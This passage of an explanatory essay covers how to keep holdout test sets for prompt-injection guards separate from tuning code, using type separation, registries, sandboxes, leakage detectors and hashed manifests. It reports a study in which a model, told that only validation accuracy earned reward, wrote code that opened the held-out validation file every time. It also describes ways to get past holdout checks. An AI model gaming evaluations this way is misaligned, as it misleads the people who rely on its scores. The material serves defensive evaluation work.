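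Bayizere (2026) met the same problem on a larger scale in *KinyaMed*, while building a classifier to sort patients' messages in Kinyarwanda, a language of Rwanda, by urgency. A program made 330,000 rows by wrapping 165 phrases in interchangeable openings, time expressions and closing lines. The 17,942 rows used for reporting results come from nine distinct sentences, one of which accounts for half the rows. Bayizere's acceptance program counts sentences, and it returns no verdict on this set.

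Bayizere also calculated how many independent critical cases a test needs for an 80% chance of showing that recall on them exceeds 0.91. It needs 145 if the true recall is 0.97, 365 if it is 0.95, and 1,535 if it is 0.93. A team planning a holdout has to guess its guard's true recall in advance, and if the guess is too high, the holdout will be too small. Bayizere notes that even these numbers are too low for data made from templates, because the calculation treats the cases as independent.

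Bayizere names two exceptions. Variants are partly new observations if the wrapping changes a sentence's syntax, register or content, or if the surface form helps determine the right answer. If a language model rewrote each attack from scratch, the first exception could well apply to a guard that is sensitive to wording. It wouldn't apply if the ten variants differed only in the recipient's name.

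### Finding exact and near duplicates

To find the cases that must stay together, a team usually starts by computing a hash of each case (a short fingerprint that changes if any byte changes) and comparing the hashes. It then repeats the comparison after evening out differences in formatting, such as spacing.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious SkillBench*, combined malicious Skills from 11 public collections and removed duplicates. Skills are packages of instructions and scripts that people install to give an AI agent a new ability. Hashing cut 8,414 records to 7,562, and standardizing the formatting removed only 23 more. They also excluded 34 Skills that one collection labelled malicious and another labelled benign. A team that pools data from several sources should expect some conflicting labels.

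They then grouped the remaining 7,539 malicious Skills by similarity of structure and text, which gave 4,588 families. They had to use similarity because they hadn't made the Skills and couldn't look up which ones shared a template. To check the grouping, they had a language model do a blind review of 72 pairs from within families. This review could show that some pairs didn't belong together, but it couldn't find related Skills that the method had put in different families.

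Failing to group related cases is probably the more serious error, since they can end up on opposite sides of a split. In Bayizere, for example, two sentences describe the same fever and rash, one in the patient's words and one in a relative's. They share 40% of their combined vocabulary, below the project's 85% threshold for near duplicates. They stay in one group only because the record of who wrote what for which symptom lists them together.

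The invented team has an advantage over Wang and colleagues because it generated its own cases and can store a template number with each. It can use those numbers to test a similarity measure before applying it to anyone else's data. Its 200 malicious cases form 900 pairs from the same template and 19,000 pairs from different ones. If the similarity scores of the two sets overlap heavily, no threshold will separate them well, and the team will have to group cases by hand.

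Another way is to compare what the cases test, regardless of wording. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a guard that checks an agent's proposed actions against written policies, such as "a single transfer must not exceed $500". They gave each case a key made up of the policy's limit, the operation, the deciding arguments and the label, and kept cases with the same key in the same split. For a prompt-injection guard, a similar key might combine the attacker's aim, the place where the text is hidden and the technique used to persuade the agent.

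Shang and colleagues also searched the training data for the closest match to each test item, on a scale where 1 means identical wording. No test request appeared in training, and the median closest match scored 0.05. The policy clauses were closer to the training data, with a median of 0.22 and one exact copy. They point out that even with low scores, the generating model could have given the training and test data the same writing style.

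Some cases belong to more than one group, such as an attack that joins two templates. It is safest to merge groups that share a case. Bayizere keeps two phrases together if one contains the other, because training on the longer phrase exposes a model to all of the shorter one, even though an exact-match check finds no overlap. Merging leaves fewer independent units, and a few carelessly written cases that join templates could put most of the 20 templates into a single group.

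The matching program can also be wrong. Bayizere found three faults that would have dropped rows from the leakage analysis without any error message. The largest occurred because the generator removed the full stop from the end of a phrase before adding a time expression. The stored phrase then no longer matched its own rows, and the program credited them to a shorter phrase that began the same way. At that time, 57 of the 100 authored phrases ended in punctuation. The guard's team could catch most such faults by having the program stop whenever a case matches no template or more than one.

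A correct measurement also doesn't help if nobody looks at it. An earlier version of Bayizere's corpus had a "family holdout", intended to contain phrases unseen in training. Its manifest, a file that describes the dataset and its splits, had a field for the share of evaluation rows built on training phrases. From the first commit, its value was 100%. People had looked at two other fields, which both correctly showed zero overlap. Overlap can be zero in one unit and complete in another, so any report of "no overlap" has to name the unit. The simplest protection is to make the scoring program stop when the share of overlapping rows is above a limit the team has set.

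### When overlap changes the score

With 100% overlap, the KinyaMed family holdout wasn't held out. That figure doesn't measure how much any model gained from the overlap, and the split had no clean rows left for comparison. In two other projects, the researchers could make the comparison, and the overlap hardly mattered.

Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, trained a language model to judge whether a translation of a problem into formal logic is equivalent to a reference translation. None of the 950 candidate translations in their test shared an identifier with a training case, but when they compared the problems' text, they found that 298 (31.4%) came from problems that were also in training under other identifiers. Elsewhere they still write that the training problems are strictly disjoint from the evaluation splits, which shows how easily a check of identifiers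 can be mistaken for a check of content. The AUROC (the same measure as the AUC above) was 0.961 on all 950 translations and 0.955 on the 652 whose problems were not in training.

The difference is plausibly small because the model has to judge a particular translation, and remembering the problem doesn't reveal whether a new translation is right. The comparison also understates the gap between the overlapping cases and the rest, because the 950 cases include the 652. If AUROC were a simple average, a fall of 0.006 after removing 31.4% of the cases would mean that the overlapping cases scored about 0.019 higher than the rest. It isn't, so that figure is only a rough guide, but the effect is still small.

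*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) studies detectors that decide whether a case breaks a regulation. Their own detector reads the internal activations of a language model and needs only a few labelled examples. They found that 68% of their test cases shared a source rule with the training data. Restricting the test to cases with unseen rules left the AUROC almost unchanged (0.962 against 0.956).

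Their main result explains why the effect was small. When they deleted the rule from a case or replaced it with a different one, the detectors' accuracy didn't change. A detector that ignores the rule can't benefit from having seen it before. This is a worse problem, and a team that took the small effect as a sign of good generalisation would have been wrong.

Withholding larger units gave very different results, which checking only for shared rules would not have revealed. Across eleven datasets, the detector's average AUROC was 0.849 when Sadhu and colleagues calibrated it on examples from the dataset they were testing, and 0.728 when they calibrated it on the other ten. A model that only counts words also reached 0.728. When they withheld all the safety datasets or all the compliance datasets, the detector performed at about chance (0.55 and 0.48). A threshold carried over from other domains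 gave false-positive rates of 77% to 94%.

Overlap can raise a score noticeably, as it did when Evertz and colleagues leaked test data into training. Whether it matters depends on whether the system uses what the two sides share, not just on how much they share. A practical way to measure the effect is to score the holdout twice, once in full and once without the cases that have a relative in the tuning split, and publish both scores.

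The clean cases may be easier or harder than the ones the team removed, which could hide an effect or create one. There may also be no clean cases left. The invented team split its attacks randomly in half, so removing every held-out attack whose template also appears in the tuning split would almost always leave none. The team would have to split again by template and rebuild the guard from the tuning side. A team can do this with a trained detector, but authors who wrote rules by hand can't forget the templates they have seen.

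### What each kind of separation leaves in common

If a program generates the cases, the easiest way to get a new holdout is to run it again with a different random seed. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) does this to test whether language models can read the log of an agent's run and find the step where it went wrong. Zhu and Pu's program planted faults at known steps, in pairs of logs that differed only in where the fault began. They kept both logs of a pair in the same split and calculated uncertainty by resampling whole pairs. For the blind holdout, they generated 216 logs with a new seed and froze them before running any model.

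The results held up on the new logs, with accuracy on complete logs changing by at most 4.9 percentage points and again falling to zero when Zhu and Pu removed the content of the agent's decisions. Because they were testing existing models, the new logs mainly help rule out prompts and scoring rules that happened to suit the first batch. The new logs still come from the same program, with its three task domains and six ways of planting a fault, and Zhu and Pu claim only that the results generalise within that family of faults.

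Zhu and Pu also tested the models on 218 public logs of failures that nobody had planted. With complete logs, the models picked out the decisive step in 9.6% to 24.3% of cases, compared with 33.8% to 97.2% on the generated logs. The tasks aren't identical, and Zhu and Pu shortened long requests in the public logs, but the gap is large. The finding that models need the logs' content also held on the public logs, but the accuracy figures didn't. If the invented team ran its generator again, it would get more variants of the same 20 templates, which is no better than the random half it already has.

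Shang and colleagues held out whole scenarios, each a simulated workplace with its own database and tools. They trained on 698 scenarios and tested on 187 others from groups that also appear in training, and on 67 from groups that don't. The trained guard let a violation through in 8.22% of attack episodes from groups that appear in training and 7.89% from groups that don't.

That might mean the guard learned to apply policies in general, or that the unfamiliar groups weren't very different. Shang and colleagues formed the groups by deleting the number at the end of each scenario's name, and they caution that different groups may still cover similar subject matter. Both test sets also use the same simulated environment, ten kinds of policy and policy templates as the training data, and the same Claude models wrote the requests, proposed the actions and suggested the labels. Shang and colleagues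 say the tests therefore can't show that the guard generalises to new types of policy or to other deployments. On VIOLA, a benchmark from outside this process, the guard wrongly blocked at least one action in 66.7% of benign runs, compared with 7.5% and 5.9% in their own tests. The VIOLA figure is rough because it comes from only 18 benign runs, and a single false alarm among about fifteen actions is enough for a run to count as wrongly blocked.

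Their analysis shows that grouping doesn't always reduce precision much. Two versions of the guard differed by 2.6 percentage points in missed attacks on the familiar groups. Resampling single episodes gave an interval of 1.3 to 4.1 points, and resampling whole scenarios gave 1.2 to 4.2. Each scenario had only about three attack episodes, so there was less repetition to correct for than in a suite with ten variants per template.

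Wang and colleagues compared three splits of the same data. Their best trained detector, which uses word frequencies, had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the malicious and benign classes) of 0.932 on a random split. Keeping each family of malicious Skills on one side of the split lowered this only to 0.916, but holding out three entire collections lowered it to 0.665. If they had stopped after splitting by family, they would have had good reason to think the detector was sound.

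Almost all of the performance loss came from false alarms. On the held-out collections, the detector still caught 95.6% of malicious Skills, but it flagged 340 of 545 benign ones (62.4%), compared with 9.4% on the random split. Wang and colleagues conclude that it treats unfamiliar benign styles as malicious. Balancing the data lowered the false-alarm rate only to 43.3%.

The 62.4% figure is uncertain for the reason given in the template arithmetic. All 545 benign Skills came from two collections, and one of them supplied 293 of the false alarms. This is strong evidence that a detector can fail on a new source, but two collections are too few to estimate how often it would. Wang and colleagues also note that sources differ in several ways, including how people built the Skills, how they labelled them and the mix of malicious and benign, so we can't tell from this split which difference caused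 the drop.

A held-out source can be closely related to the system under test. Wang and colleagues ran some ready-made scanners, including SkillFortify, on the same held-out collections. One collection, SkillFortifyBench, is related to SkillFortify, whose macro-F1 fell from 0.349 to 0.254 when that collection was excluded. They describe this as sensitivity to source overlap, not as evidence of memorisation.

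## Keeping holdout cases out of the code that is tuned

A written rule about which cases belong in the holdout doesn't prevent a team's programs from using them. Meiklejohn found this when his research program opened recordings of the songs he had reserved. A simple precaution is to write the tuning code so that it fails when someone passes it a holdout case.

### How a type makes a mistaken call fail

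A type is a category that a programming language assigns to a value, such as text, whole number or date. It determines what a program can do with the value. For example, a program can multiply two whole numbers but not two dates. Programmers can also define their own types and declare which type a function accepts, so that passing it anything else causes an error.

Type-level separation applies this to test data. The team defines one type for tuning cases and another for holdout cases, even though both contain the same fields, and writes every tuning function to accept only tuning cases. This Python sketch does so for the invented guard:

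```python
from dataclasses import dataclass
from typing import Protocol

@dataclass(frozen=True)
class TuningCase:
    text: str
    malicious: bool

@dataclass(frozen=True)
class HoldoutCase:
    text: str
    malicious: bool

@dataclass(frozen=True)
class Totals:
    attacks: int
    attacks_blocked: int
    benign: int
    benign_blocked: int

class Guard(Protocol):
    def blocks(self, text: str) -> bool: ...   # text only, no label

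def tune(cases: list[TuningCase]) -> Guard:
    if any(type(c) is not TuningCase for c in cases):
        raise TypeError("tune() accepts tuning cases only")
    return build_guard(cases)       # the team's own tuning code

def score_holdout(guard: Guard) -> Totals:
    results = [(c.malicious, guard.blocks(c.text))
               for c in load_holdout()]        # a list of HoldoutCase
    return Totals(
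        attacks=sum(m for m, b in results),
        attacks_blocked=sum(m and b for m, b in results),
        benign=sum(not m for m, b in results),
        benign_blocked=sum(b and not m for m, b in results),
    )
```

If a developer who wants more examples writes `tune(load_holdout())`, a type checker, which reads code without running it, will report that `tune` expects tuning cases but would get holdout cases. The developer may see this in the editor within seconds. But Python ignores type declarations when it runs a program, so a developer who doesn't use a checker would get no warning from them. In the sketch, `tune` therefore also checks each case and stops with an error before any tuning happens if it finds a holdout case.

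The two types need different names, and the language must tell types apart by name. In Python, `TuningCase` and `HoldoutCase` are separate types even though their fields match. TypeScript normally compares types by their fields, so the two would be interchangeable and the mistaken call would pass the type check.

The guard receives only the text of a case, so it cannot read the label. A guard that took the whole record and passed it to a language model could easily, if accidentally, include a field that gives the answer away, such as a template number that only attacks have. The scorer should also shuffle the cases and start a fresh guard for each one. Otherwise a guard that keeps a memory of earlier inputs could detect ten variants of one template in a row.

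The scorer returns only four totals. For the invented guard they would be 100 attacks, 94 attacks blocked, 100 benign inputs and 3 benign inputs blocked. The developers learn that the guard missed six attacks but not which ones, so they can't write a rule for each. `score_holdout` loads the cases itself because, if it accepted a list of cases, a caller could pass them one at a time and recover every result.

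Developers who see only total scores can't tell whether a "missed attack" was really a mislabelled benign input. Someone who doesn't tune the guard would have to check.

A developer can learn about the held-out attacks even if the scorer returns only totals. They could submit a dummy guard that blocks every input containing the word "calendar", and the scorer would return the number of held-out attacks that contain it. Twenty such calls, each with a different word, would give a fair picture of the attackers' vocabulary. The sketch does not limit the number of calls, and the most developed version of this idea mainly addresses that problem.

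### Evaluating often and assessing once

Roth (2026), in *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows*, describes a set of typed steps for building a model from a table of data, with versions in Python and R. By "grammar", Roth means a small set of operations with rules about which combinations are valid. There are eight:

| Step | What it does | Data it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| split | Divides the data into training, validation and test parts | Any table |
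| cv | Sets up rotating folds for cross-validation | Training data, with or without validation data |
| prepare | Scales, encodes and fills in features | Training and validation data |
| fit | Trains a model | Training and validation data |
| predict | Applies a model | Any table |
| evaluate | Scores a model, as often as the user likes | Anything from the split except test data |
| explain | Reports which features matter to a model | Any table, or none |
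| assess | Scores a model on the holdout, once | Test data that nobody has assessed yet |

The rules depend on a registry. When a user calls `split`, the software computes a fingerprint of each part from its contents and records whether the part is training, validation or test data. Later steps look up the fingerprint of any table they receive, and `fit` stops with an error if the table isn't in the registry or is recorded as test data. Roth's earlier versions attached a tag to the table instead, but ordinary operations such as merging two tables erased the tag.

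In this scheme, `evaluate` and `assess` do nearly the same arithmetic but serve different purposes. Roth takes the distinction from education research, where Michael Scriven separated formative evaluation, which helps improve unfinished work, from summative evaluation, which judges the finished product. A developer can call `evaluate` on validation data hundreds of times and change the model after each call. The software counts these calls as a warning about repeated selection but never blocks them. After the first call to `assess`, the registry marks the holdout as used, and any later call on it fails, even with a different model. A team with five candidate guards would have to choose one using `evaluate` and then assess only that one. Most libraries would let the team assess all five and report the best, a practice that noticeably raised the typical score in Roth's companion study of 2,047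 datasets.

The steps also return different types. `evaluate` returns `Metrics`, and `assess` returns `Evidence`, which no step accepts as input. If the program that produces the team's published report accepted only `Evidence`, nobody could publish a validation score as a holdout score by accident.

Roth separates static rejection from call-time rejection. Some errors are visible from the types alone, such as passing a whole data split to a function that needs a trained model. But Roth's training and test tables have the same type and differ only in what the registry records about them, so `fit(s.test, "y")` is valid code that fails only when run. A second call to `assess` also fails at call time, because whether it is the second depends on what the program did earlier.

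The guard sketch gives tuning and holdout cases different types, so a checker can find the mistake before anyone runs the code. Static checks can also limit reuse in some languages. In Rust, once a function takes ownership of a value, the compiler rejects any line that uses it again. But the program could still load the holdout from disk a second time, so this doesn't guarantee that the holdout is used only once.

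Roth acknowledges that the registry lasts for only one session, so restarting Python makes the holdout assessable again. This is a serious gap for teams that use coding agents, since an agent that starts a new Python process for each command would get an empty registry every time. Roth says such settings need another layer that keeps records across sessions, and leaves that to later work.

The registry also doesn't connect one split to another. After assessing on one holdout, a user can split the same data again with a different random seed and assess again. The second call succeeds because the new holdout has a new fingerprint. In the invented example, the new holdout would contain 100 of the 200 attacks. On average, 50 of them would come from the old holdout, whose score the team has seen, and 50 from the old tuning split, which the team used to build the guard.

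The grammar also can't detect anything that happens before the split. If the invented team collected common phrases from all 400 cases, stored them as a column, and then split the table, the grammar would accept the split. A smaller gap is that tables with columns the software can't fingerprint pass without a check. A user can also switch off every check with a setting. Roth compares this to Rust's `unsafe` blocks, which let programmers bypass some of the language's checks but leave a visible mark in the code. A reviewer should search for that setting first.

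The strongest argument for this approach is that it works even if nobody, including a language model writing the code, remembers the rule. The main doubt is whether people would use it properly. Roth, who develops the software, hasn't yet tested whether it reduces mistakes in human-written code, and says that if it doesn't, the grammar would be correct but "practically inert". There is some discouraging evidence about a milder safeguard, pipelines, a feature of machine-learning libraries that prevents test data from influencing data preparation if people use it correctly. In *Data Leakage in Notebooks*, Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022) found that only 5.5% of the notebooks they studied used pipelines, and 18.1% of those still had the kind of leak that pipelines are meant to prevent, compared with 12.3% of all notebooks. Notebooks with pipelines probably do more data preparation,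 so the comparison doesn't show that pipelines cause leaks, but having the safe tool clearly wasn't enough. Roth's version is stricter, because `fit` rejects data that didn't come through `split`.

A guard built from hand-written rules wouldn't work with Roth's software, since it has no training step for `fit` to check. The invented team would have to borrow the design. It should copy `split_group`, a variant of `split` that keeps related cases together, and use it to keep each template on one side of the split. If each template counts as one observation, the team has only 20. For 10 to 29 observations, Roth recommends trying a single model, testing on each observation in turn, and reporting "massive uncertainty".

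### Removing the holdout from the file system

Types restrict what functions can pass to each other, but code can also open files. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) covers both routes in a design for automated research systems in which a language model proposes hypotheses and writes the code to test them.

Before the language model writes anything, Sargsyan's main program, the orchestrator, generates a harness, a fixed Python script that controls the data and the statistical test. The language model fills in a few functions, chiefly one called `optimize`. The harness reads the exploration file, which serves as the tuning split, and passes a copy of its contents to `optimize`. When `optimize` returns a trained model, the harness loads the validation file, measures the errors and runs the test. The generated code never receives validation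 data as an argument during optimization, and it doesn't choose the test.

Sargsyan points out that this limits only the arguments. The generated code runs with the same file permissions as the harness, so a single line that reads the validation file by name would defeat the design. The sample harness also begins by importing the generated code into its own process, and an imported Python module can replace functions in other modules, including the statistical test. The guard sketch has a similar weakness, because a guard running in the same process as the scorer could find the labels in memory. The team should run the guard as a separate program that receives text and returns a verdict.

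Sargsyan uses an operating-system boundary to keep generated code from reading the validation file. Linux lets an ordinary user start a process with its own view of the file system, known as a mount namespace. The generated code runs in one where the data folder contains only the exploration file. Any program it starts has the same restricted view, so the code can't reach the validation file by using its full path, searching the disk or running a helper program. Validation happens later, in a separate step, on a model that can no longer change.

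To test the boundary, Sargsyan had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write code under two prompts. An honest prompt gave ordinary instructions. An adversarial prompt said that only validation accuracy would earn a reward, and told the model to load any validation or test data it could find. Both prompts included the exact location of the validation file. Sargsyan generated 50 programs with each prompt on each of two datasets, a private synthetic one and a public one about wines. Each program ran twice, once with the data folder intact and once inside the namespace. Sargsyan recorded a leak when the operating system reported that the program, or anything it started, had opened the validation file.

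Under the adversarial prompt, the leak rate was 1.00 without isolation and 0.00 with it, on both datasets. Every usable program tried to open the file, and every attempt inside the namespace failed. Under the honest prompt, no program tried to open the file, so the leak rate was zero with or without isolation. One of the 200 programs didn't compile, which left 49 in its group.

The adversarial result is good evidence that the boundary works against code that goes straight to a known location. It doesn't test more inventive attacks, because the model had the path and apparently had no need to try anything else. The result under the honest prompt is weaker than it looks. If honest programs read the file 1% of the time, there would still be about a 37% chance that none of 100 programs read it, and a coding agent may run thousands of programs during a project. The honest prompt also didn't reproduce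 the situation of a coding agent that has a poor score and an instruction to raise it.

In the released software, the orchestrator did not yet call the sandbox. Sargsyan built and tested the sandbox as a separate component, and the paper's case studies relied on the harness alone. A reader who saw only the leak rates could easily assume that the sandbox protected the whole system.

The sandbox also can't hide public data. The wine dataset comes with scikit-learn, a Python library, so a program could rebuild the validation cases from the library without opening the file. Sargsyan searched the generated code for this and found no instances, but says the file boundary couldn't have prevented it. The same limit applies to attack templates taken from public write-ups.

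A more ordinary risk is that copies of the holdout exist elsewhere. Sargsyan's guarantee covers only data that exist solely in files the orchestrator controls. The files that Meiklejohn's first clean-up missed were in shared storage outside the project folder, so hiding the data folder would not have affected them. Version-control history also keeps old copies of files that someone has since moved or deleted. The safest arrangement is to run the tuning job on an account or machine that has never held the holdout, with network access closed unless the job needs it.

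### Checking code, marking data and refusing runs

A team that can't rebuild an inherited evaluation around new types or a sandbox can still search the code for leaks, track the data while the program runs, or block runs that include held-out cases.

Much of the work on checking code builds on a four-year-old study by Yang and colleagues. Their program traces how data pass between variables in a notebook without running it. It distinguishes operations that handle each row separately from those that combine rows, such as taking an average or choosing the most useful features. It then looks for test rows in the training data, preparation steps that mixed test and training data, and models evaluated only on test data that the notebook uses repeatedly.

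Choosing features before splitting the data can greatly inflate the test score. In one extreme example, the data was 200 rows of random numbers with random labels, and the 25 features that best matched the labels were chosen from 10,000 before the split. A model trained on those features scored 76% on the test part, although no model could truly do better than 50%. Other preparation steps do little harm. In Roth's study, scaling the data before splitting changed the AUC by less than 0.005.

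Yang and colleagues checked their program against 100 notebooks that they had labelled by hand, 94 of which it could analyse. It reported 41 leaks, of which 40 were real (97.6% precision), and missed 19 others (67.8% recall). Later papers often quote its 92.9% accuracy, which is less informative because the right answer was "no leak" for 223 of the 282 yes-or-no judgments, three for each notebook. A program that never reported a leak would have scored 79.1%. On more than 100,000 public notebooks, Yang and colleagues' program reported a leak in 29.6%.

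The analysis can only use what is in the code. If a developer runs a cell, looks at the test score, edits the cell and runs it again, the notebook contains only the last version and the analysis counts one evaluation. It also cannot follow data that a program saves to a file and loads again. And it finds training and testing by looking for calls to particular libraries, so it would be of little use for the invented guard, whose "training" consists of people typing rules.

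Later tools have mostly made this analysis easier to use or extended it to more kinds of mistake. AlOmar, DeMario and colleagues (2025) built it into a plugin for a popular code editor, *LeakageDetector*. They relied on the accuracy that Yang and colleagues had reported and asked eight volunteers what they thought of the plugin. Its fix for repeated use of a test set renames the variable and adds a note telling the developer to load new test data. The developer still has to obtain that data, because renaming the old data would fix nothing. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (2025) works in another editor, supports notebooks and uses a language model to suggest corrections. *scicode-lint* (2026) uses a language model to look for 66 patterns, including leaks across time, for which the paper says no existing tool documents a check. On labelled notebooks it found every problem, but only 65% of its warnings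 were right, and the paper acknowledges that the older analyses are more precise on the leaks they target.

Tracking data while a program runs can find leaks that are hard to see in the code. *foldguard*, a Python package whose first version appeared in August 2026, marks the test data, and the mark carries over to most values computed from them. The package allows a program to compute a score from marked data, but reports a violation when marked data reach a training function or determine which branch the program takes or which option it selects. If the invented team's code tried a hundred cut-offs on the holdout and kept the best, foldguard would report the line where that happened. It would find nothing if a developer chose a cut-off by looking at a chart of the same scores and typed it in.

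Foldguard's developer tried the package on 30 public evaluation programs, running 10 directly and retyping the evaluation code of the other 20. Of the 23 programs with leaks, foldguard caught 15 as written, and 20 after the developer rewrote the leaky steps in forms it could follow. On the seven clean programs it raised 10 false alarms, all in custom scoring functions. These results are useful, and the developer is frank about the misses. But the developer chose the programs, hasn't named them, and has since fixed some of the faults they exposed in foldguard, so they are now tuning cases. How often this version would catch a leak in an unfamiliar program is unknown.

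All the misses occurred because the mark was lost. Converting a marked value to an ordinary number removes the mark, as does saving the data to a file and reloading it. Only some of these conversions log a warning. The developer says a clean report doesn't prove that the evaluation was sound.

In *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (2026), Ghifiardi and Rachman propose a stricter rule for Tantular Cyber, which scans code for security flaws and uses a small language model to explain what it finds. Their protocol for improving the model divides the test cases into development and held-out sets, records fingerprints of the membership lists in every run, and blocks any run that accesses held-out items during development. It also uses storage permissions to enforce a division of roles, in which the person or program proposing changes sees only development cases and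 an independent evaluator controls the held-out cases and the graders.

This plan comes closest to what a team grading its own guard needs, because it addresses who can read the holdout as well as what the code does. However, Ghifiardi and Rachman state that they haven't run the improvement loop, so there is no evidence yet about how often it would refuse a run or whether people would find ways around it. Refusal also depends on recognising held-out items. If the software compares exact fingerprints, a developer can get past the check by changing one word of a held-out attack and adding it to the tuning split.

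| Method | When it acts | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate types with a checker | Before the code runs | Plain text, arrays, files opened directly |
| Roth's registry | When a step receives data | New sessions, new splits, work done before the split |
| Sargsyan's namespace | When code tries to open a file | Public data, copies stored elsewhere |
| Static analysis | After someone has written the code | Edited and rerun cells, data reloaded from files |
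| foldguard's marks | While the program runs | Conversions that drop the mark, choices made by eye |
| Refusing runs | Before or during a run | Reworded cases, if the check is for exact matches |

For the invented team, I would combine separate types with a tuning job that has no access to the holdout files. Types take little effort to add and give an early, clear error, and withholding the files protects against code that ignores the types. Static analysis and marking make more sense for a guard with a trained component, where some of the leaks would be in library calls.

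### What types cannot stop

The guard has to read a holdout case as plain text, so the scorer in the sketch passes `c.text`, an ordinary string. A developer could collect these strings from every held-out case and pass them to a function that finds common phrases. A type checker would report no error, because that function accepts strings. Trained detectors have the same problem with arrays of numbers, because an array made from holdout cases normally has the same type as one made from tuning cases.

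The team could define a separate type for holdout text, which only the scorer is supposed to unwrap. That would catch more accidents, but the guard would still receive the raw text. If the guard logs its inputs, as security tools commonly do, scoring it will write a copy of the holdout into an ordinary file. A developer who later reads the log to look for missed attacks may not realise which entries came from the holdout.

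Files don't preserve the types either. They store the cases as lines of text, which become tuning or holdout cases when a function loads them. If someone gives the tuning loader the holdout file's path, every case in it will become a valid `TuningCase`, and `tune` will accept them all. The loader should therefore check each case against a saved list of which cases belong to which side. A coding agent that searches the project for examples might bypass the loader, and only a boundary outside the program, such as Sargsyan's, prevents that.

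None of this affects what the authors remember of the attacks they wrote. Yang and colleagues recommend a more thorough solution when a client contracts an outside team and gives it data. The client keeps the test data, and an external evaluator runs the finished model, preferably on the evaluator's own machine so that the test inputs don't reach the developers. They add that the developers have often collected the data themselves, in which case the evaluator would have to collect new data independently. That may cost too much or require expertise that only the developers have. The invented team wrote all 400 of its cases, so an evaluator could not keep any of them from it.

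## Hashing the test set, and what a hash proves

Separate types and locked folders can keep tuning code from using the holdout, but they don't show that the cases a team scores at the end are the ones it set aside. In between, someone might have fixed a typo in an attack, regenerated the benign cases or reworded the scoring rule. If the team hashes these files at the start, anyone can later check whether they have changed.

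### How SHA-256 works

SHA-256 is a public algorithm that turns any sequence of bytes into 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f). The same bytes give the same hash on any computer. The hash of "abc" begins ba7816bf. If a text editor adds a line break at the end, as many do, the hash begins edeaaff3 instead, and the remaining digits change too.

Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a team that has published a file's hash can't later swap in a different file that matches it. The only known way to recover a file from its hash is to guess files and hash each guess. A team can therefore publish the hash of a file it wants to keep private, as long as the contents are hard to guess.

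A hash depends on a file's bytes, not its meaning. Meiklejohn might have the same concert as a lossless download, an MP3 and a stream capture, and each file would have a different hash. Different hashes are therefore weak evidence that two test sets differ in content.

### A manifest for the guard

The hypothetical team has 400 test cases, a scoring program and a guard. This Python sketch writes the cases in a fixed format and builds a manifest that lists each evaluation file with its hash and records how the team produced the result.

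```python
import hashlib, json, subprocess, sys
from importlib.metadata import distributions
from pathlib import Path

FILES = {
    "cases/tuning.jsonl":  "tuning cases",
    "cases/holdout.jsonl": "holdout cases",
    "cases/split.json":    "template numbers on each side",
    "scoring/rule.txt":    "what counts as a catch",
    "scoring/score.py":    "scoring program",
    "guard/rules.py":      "guard",
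    "guard/settings.json": "guard thresholds",
}

def sha256(data: bytes) -> str:
    return hashlib.sha256(data).hexdigest()

def to_bytes(record) -> bytes:       # one fixed way to write a record
    return json.dumps(record, sort_keys=True,
                      separators=(",", ":")).encode("ascii")

def write_cases(cases, path):
    ordered = sorted(cases, key=lambda c: c["id"])
    Path(path).write_bytes(b"".join(to_bytes(c) + b"\n" for c in ordered))

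def git(*args):
    return subprocess.check_output(["git", *args], text=True).strip()

def build_manifest(supersedes=None):
    return {
        "files": {path: {"role": role,
                         "sha256": sha256(Path(path).read_bytes())}
                  for path, role in FILES.items()},
        "commit": git("rev-parse", "HEAD"),
        "uncommitted_changes": git("status", "--porcelain") != "",
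        "python": sys.version,
        "libraries": {d.metadata["Name"]: d.version
                      for d in distributions()},
        "supersedes": supersedes,    # hash of the previous manifest
    }

def check(manifest, published_hash):
    if sha256(to_bytes(manifest)) != published_hash:
        raise SystemExit("this is not the published manifest")
    now = build_manifest()
    for field in ("files", "python", "libraries"):
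        if now[field] != manifest[field]:
            raise SystemExit(f"{field} changed since the freeze")
```

The format has to be fixed before hashing, because two programs can save the same 400 cases with different spacing or field order, and the hashes would then differ. `to_bytes` always writes the fields in alphabetical order without spaces, and `write_cases` sorts the cases by identifier. Invisible characters appear as visible codes, because some prompt injections hide their instructions in them. An editor that stripped these characters would leave a harmless text labelled "malicious". Git, the version-control program, can also change line endings when files move between Windows and Linux, so the team should configure it to leave the case files unchanged.

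Decimal numbers need similar care, because programs may round them differently when saving. Shen and Zhong (2026), in *Capability-Gated Conformance Testing of Quantum Error-Correction Decoder Libraries*, tested programs that work out which errors have occurred in a quantum computer. They saved every weight as text, either as a whole number or in a notation that preserves its exact stored value. The guard's team could store its thresholds the same way.

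Each file gets its own hash, so moving a case from one file to another makes both files fail the check. A single hash of the joined files would be simpler, but it could miss the move. If the holdout file came straight after the tuning file, someone could move the last tuning case to the top of the holdout without changing the joined bytes. The split file lists the template numbers on each side, so a reader can check the grouping without opening the cases.

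The scoring program belongs in the manifest because the same outputs can earn different scores. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) graded one set of saved outputs with a strict parser and a more forgiving one in *Know2Guess*, a benchmark of whether language models admit when they can't know an answer. Eight of the nine models got the same score either way, but the ninth's score rose from 0.083 to 0.129.

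The commit, Git's identifier for a saved version of the code, describes the code that ran only if nobody edited the files after that version was saved, so the manifest also records whether there were uncommitted changes. *Manifest schema*, a reference page for a prompt-injection detector's evaluation files, makes this flag optional and says that official runs should be clean. Requiring it seems safer, since a reader can't tell whether a missing flag means a clean copy or an unchecked one. Git also leaves out any files it has been told to ignore, which is another reason to hash each file directly.

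The guard's team could copy a required field from the same page. For each comparison detector, the field records whether the detector's training data are verified as separate from the test, suspected of overlapping with it, or not disclosed by the vendor.

Library versions are easy to record, but the exact version of a model running on someone else's servers is not. *Reproducibility*, the guide to an agent-security benchmark, warns that results from commercial providers can change because of model updates and retries. If the guard calls such a model, the team can hash its own prompts and settings but not the model. It should at least save and hash every raw response, so that others can repeat the scoring even if they can't reproduce the responses.

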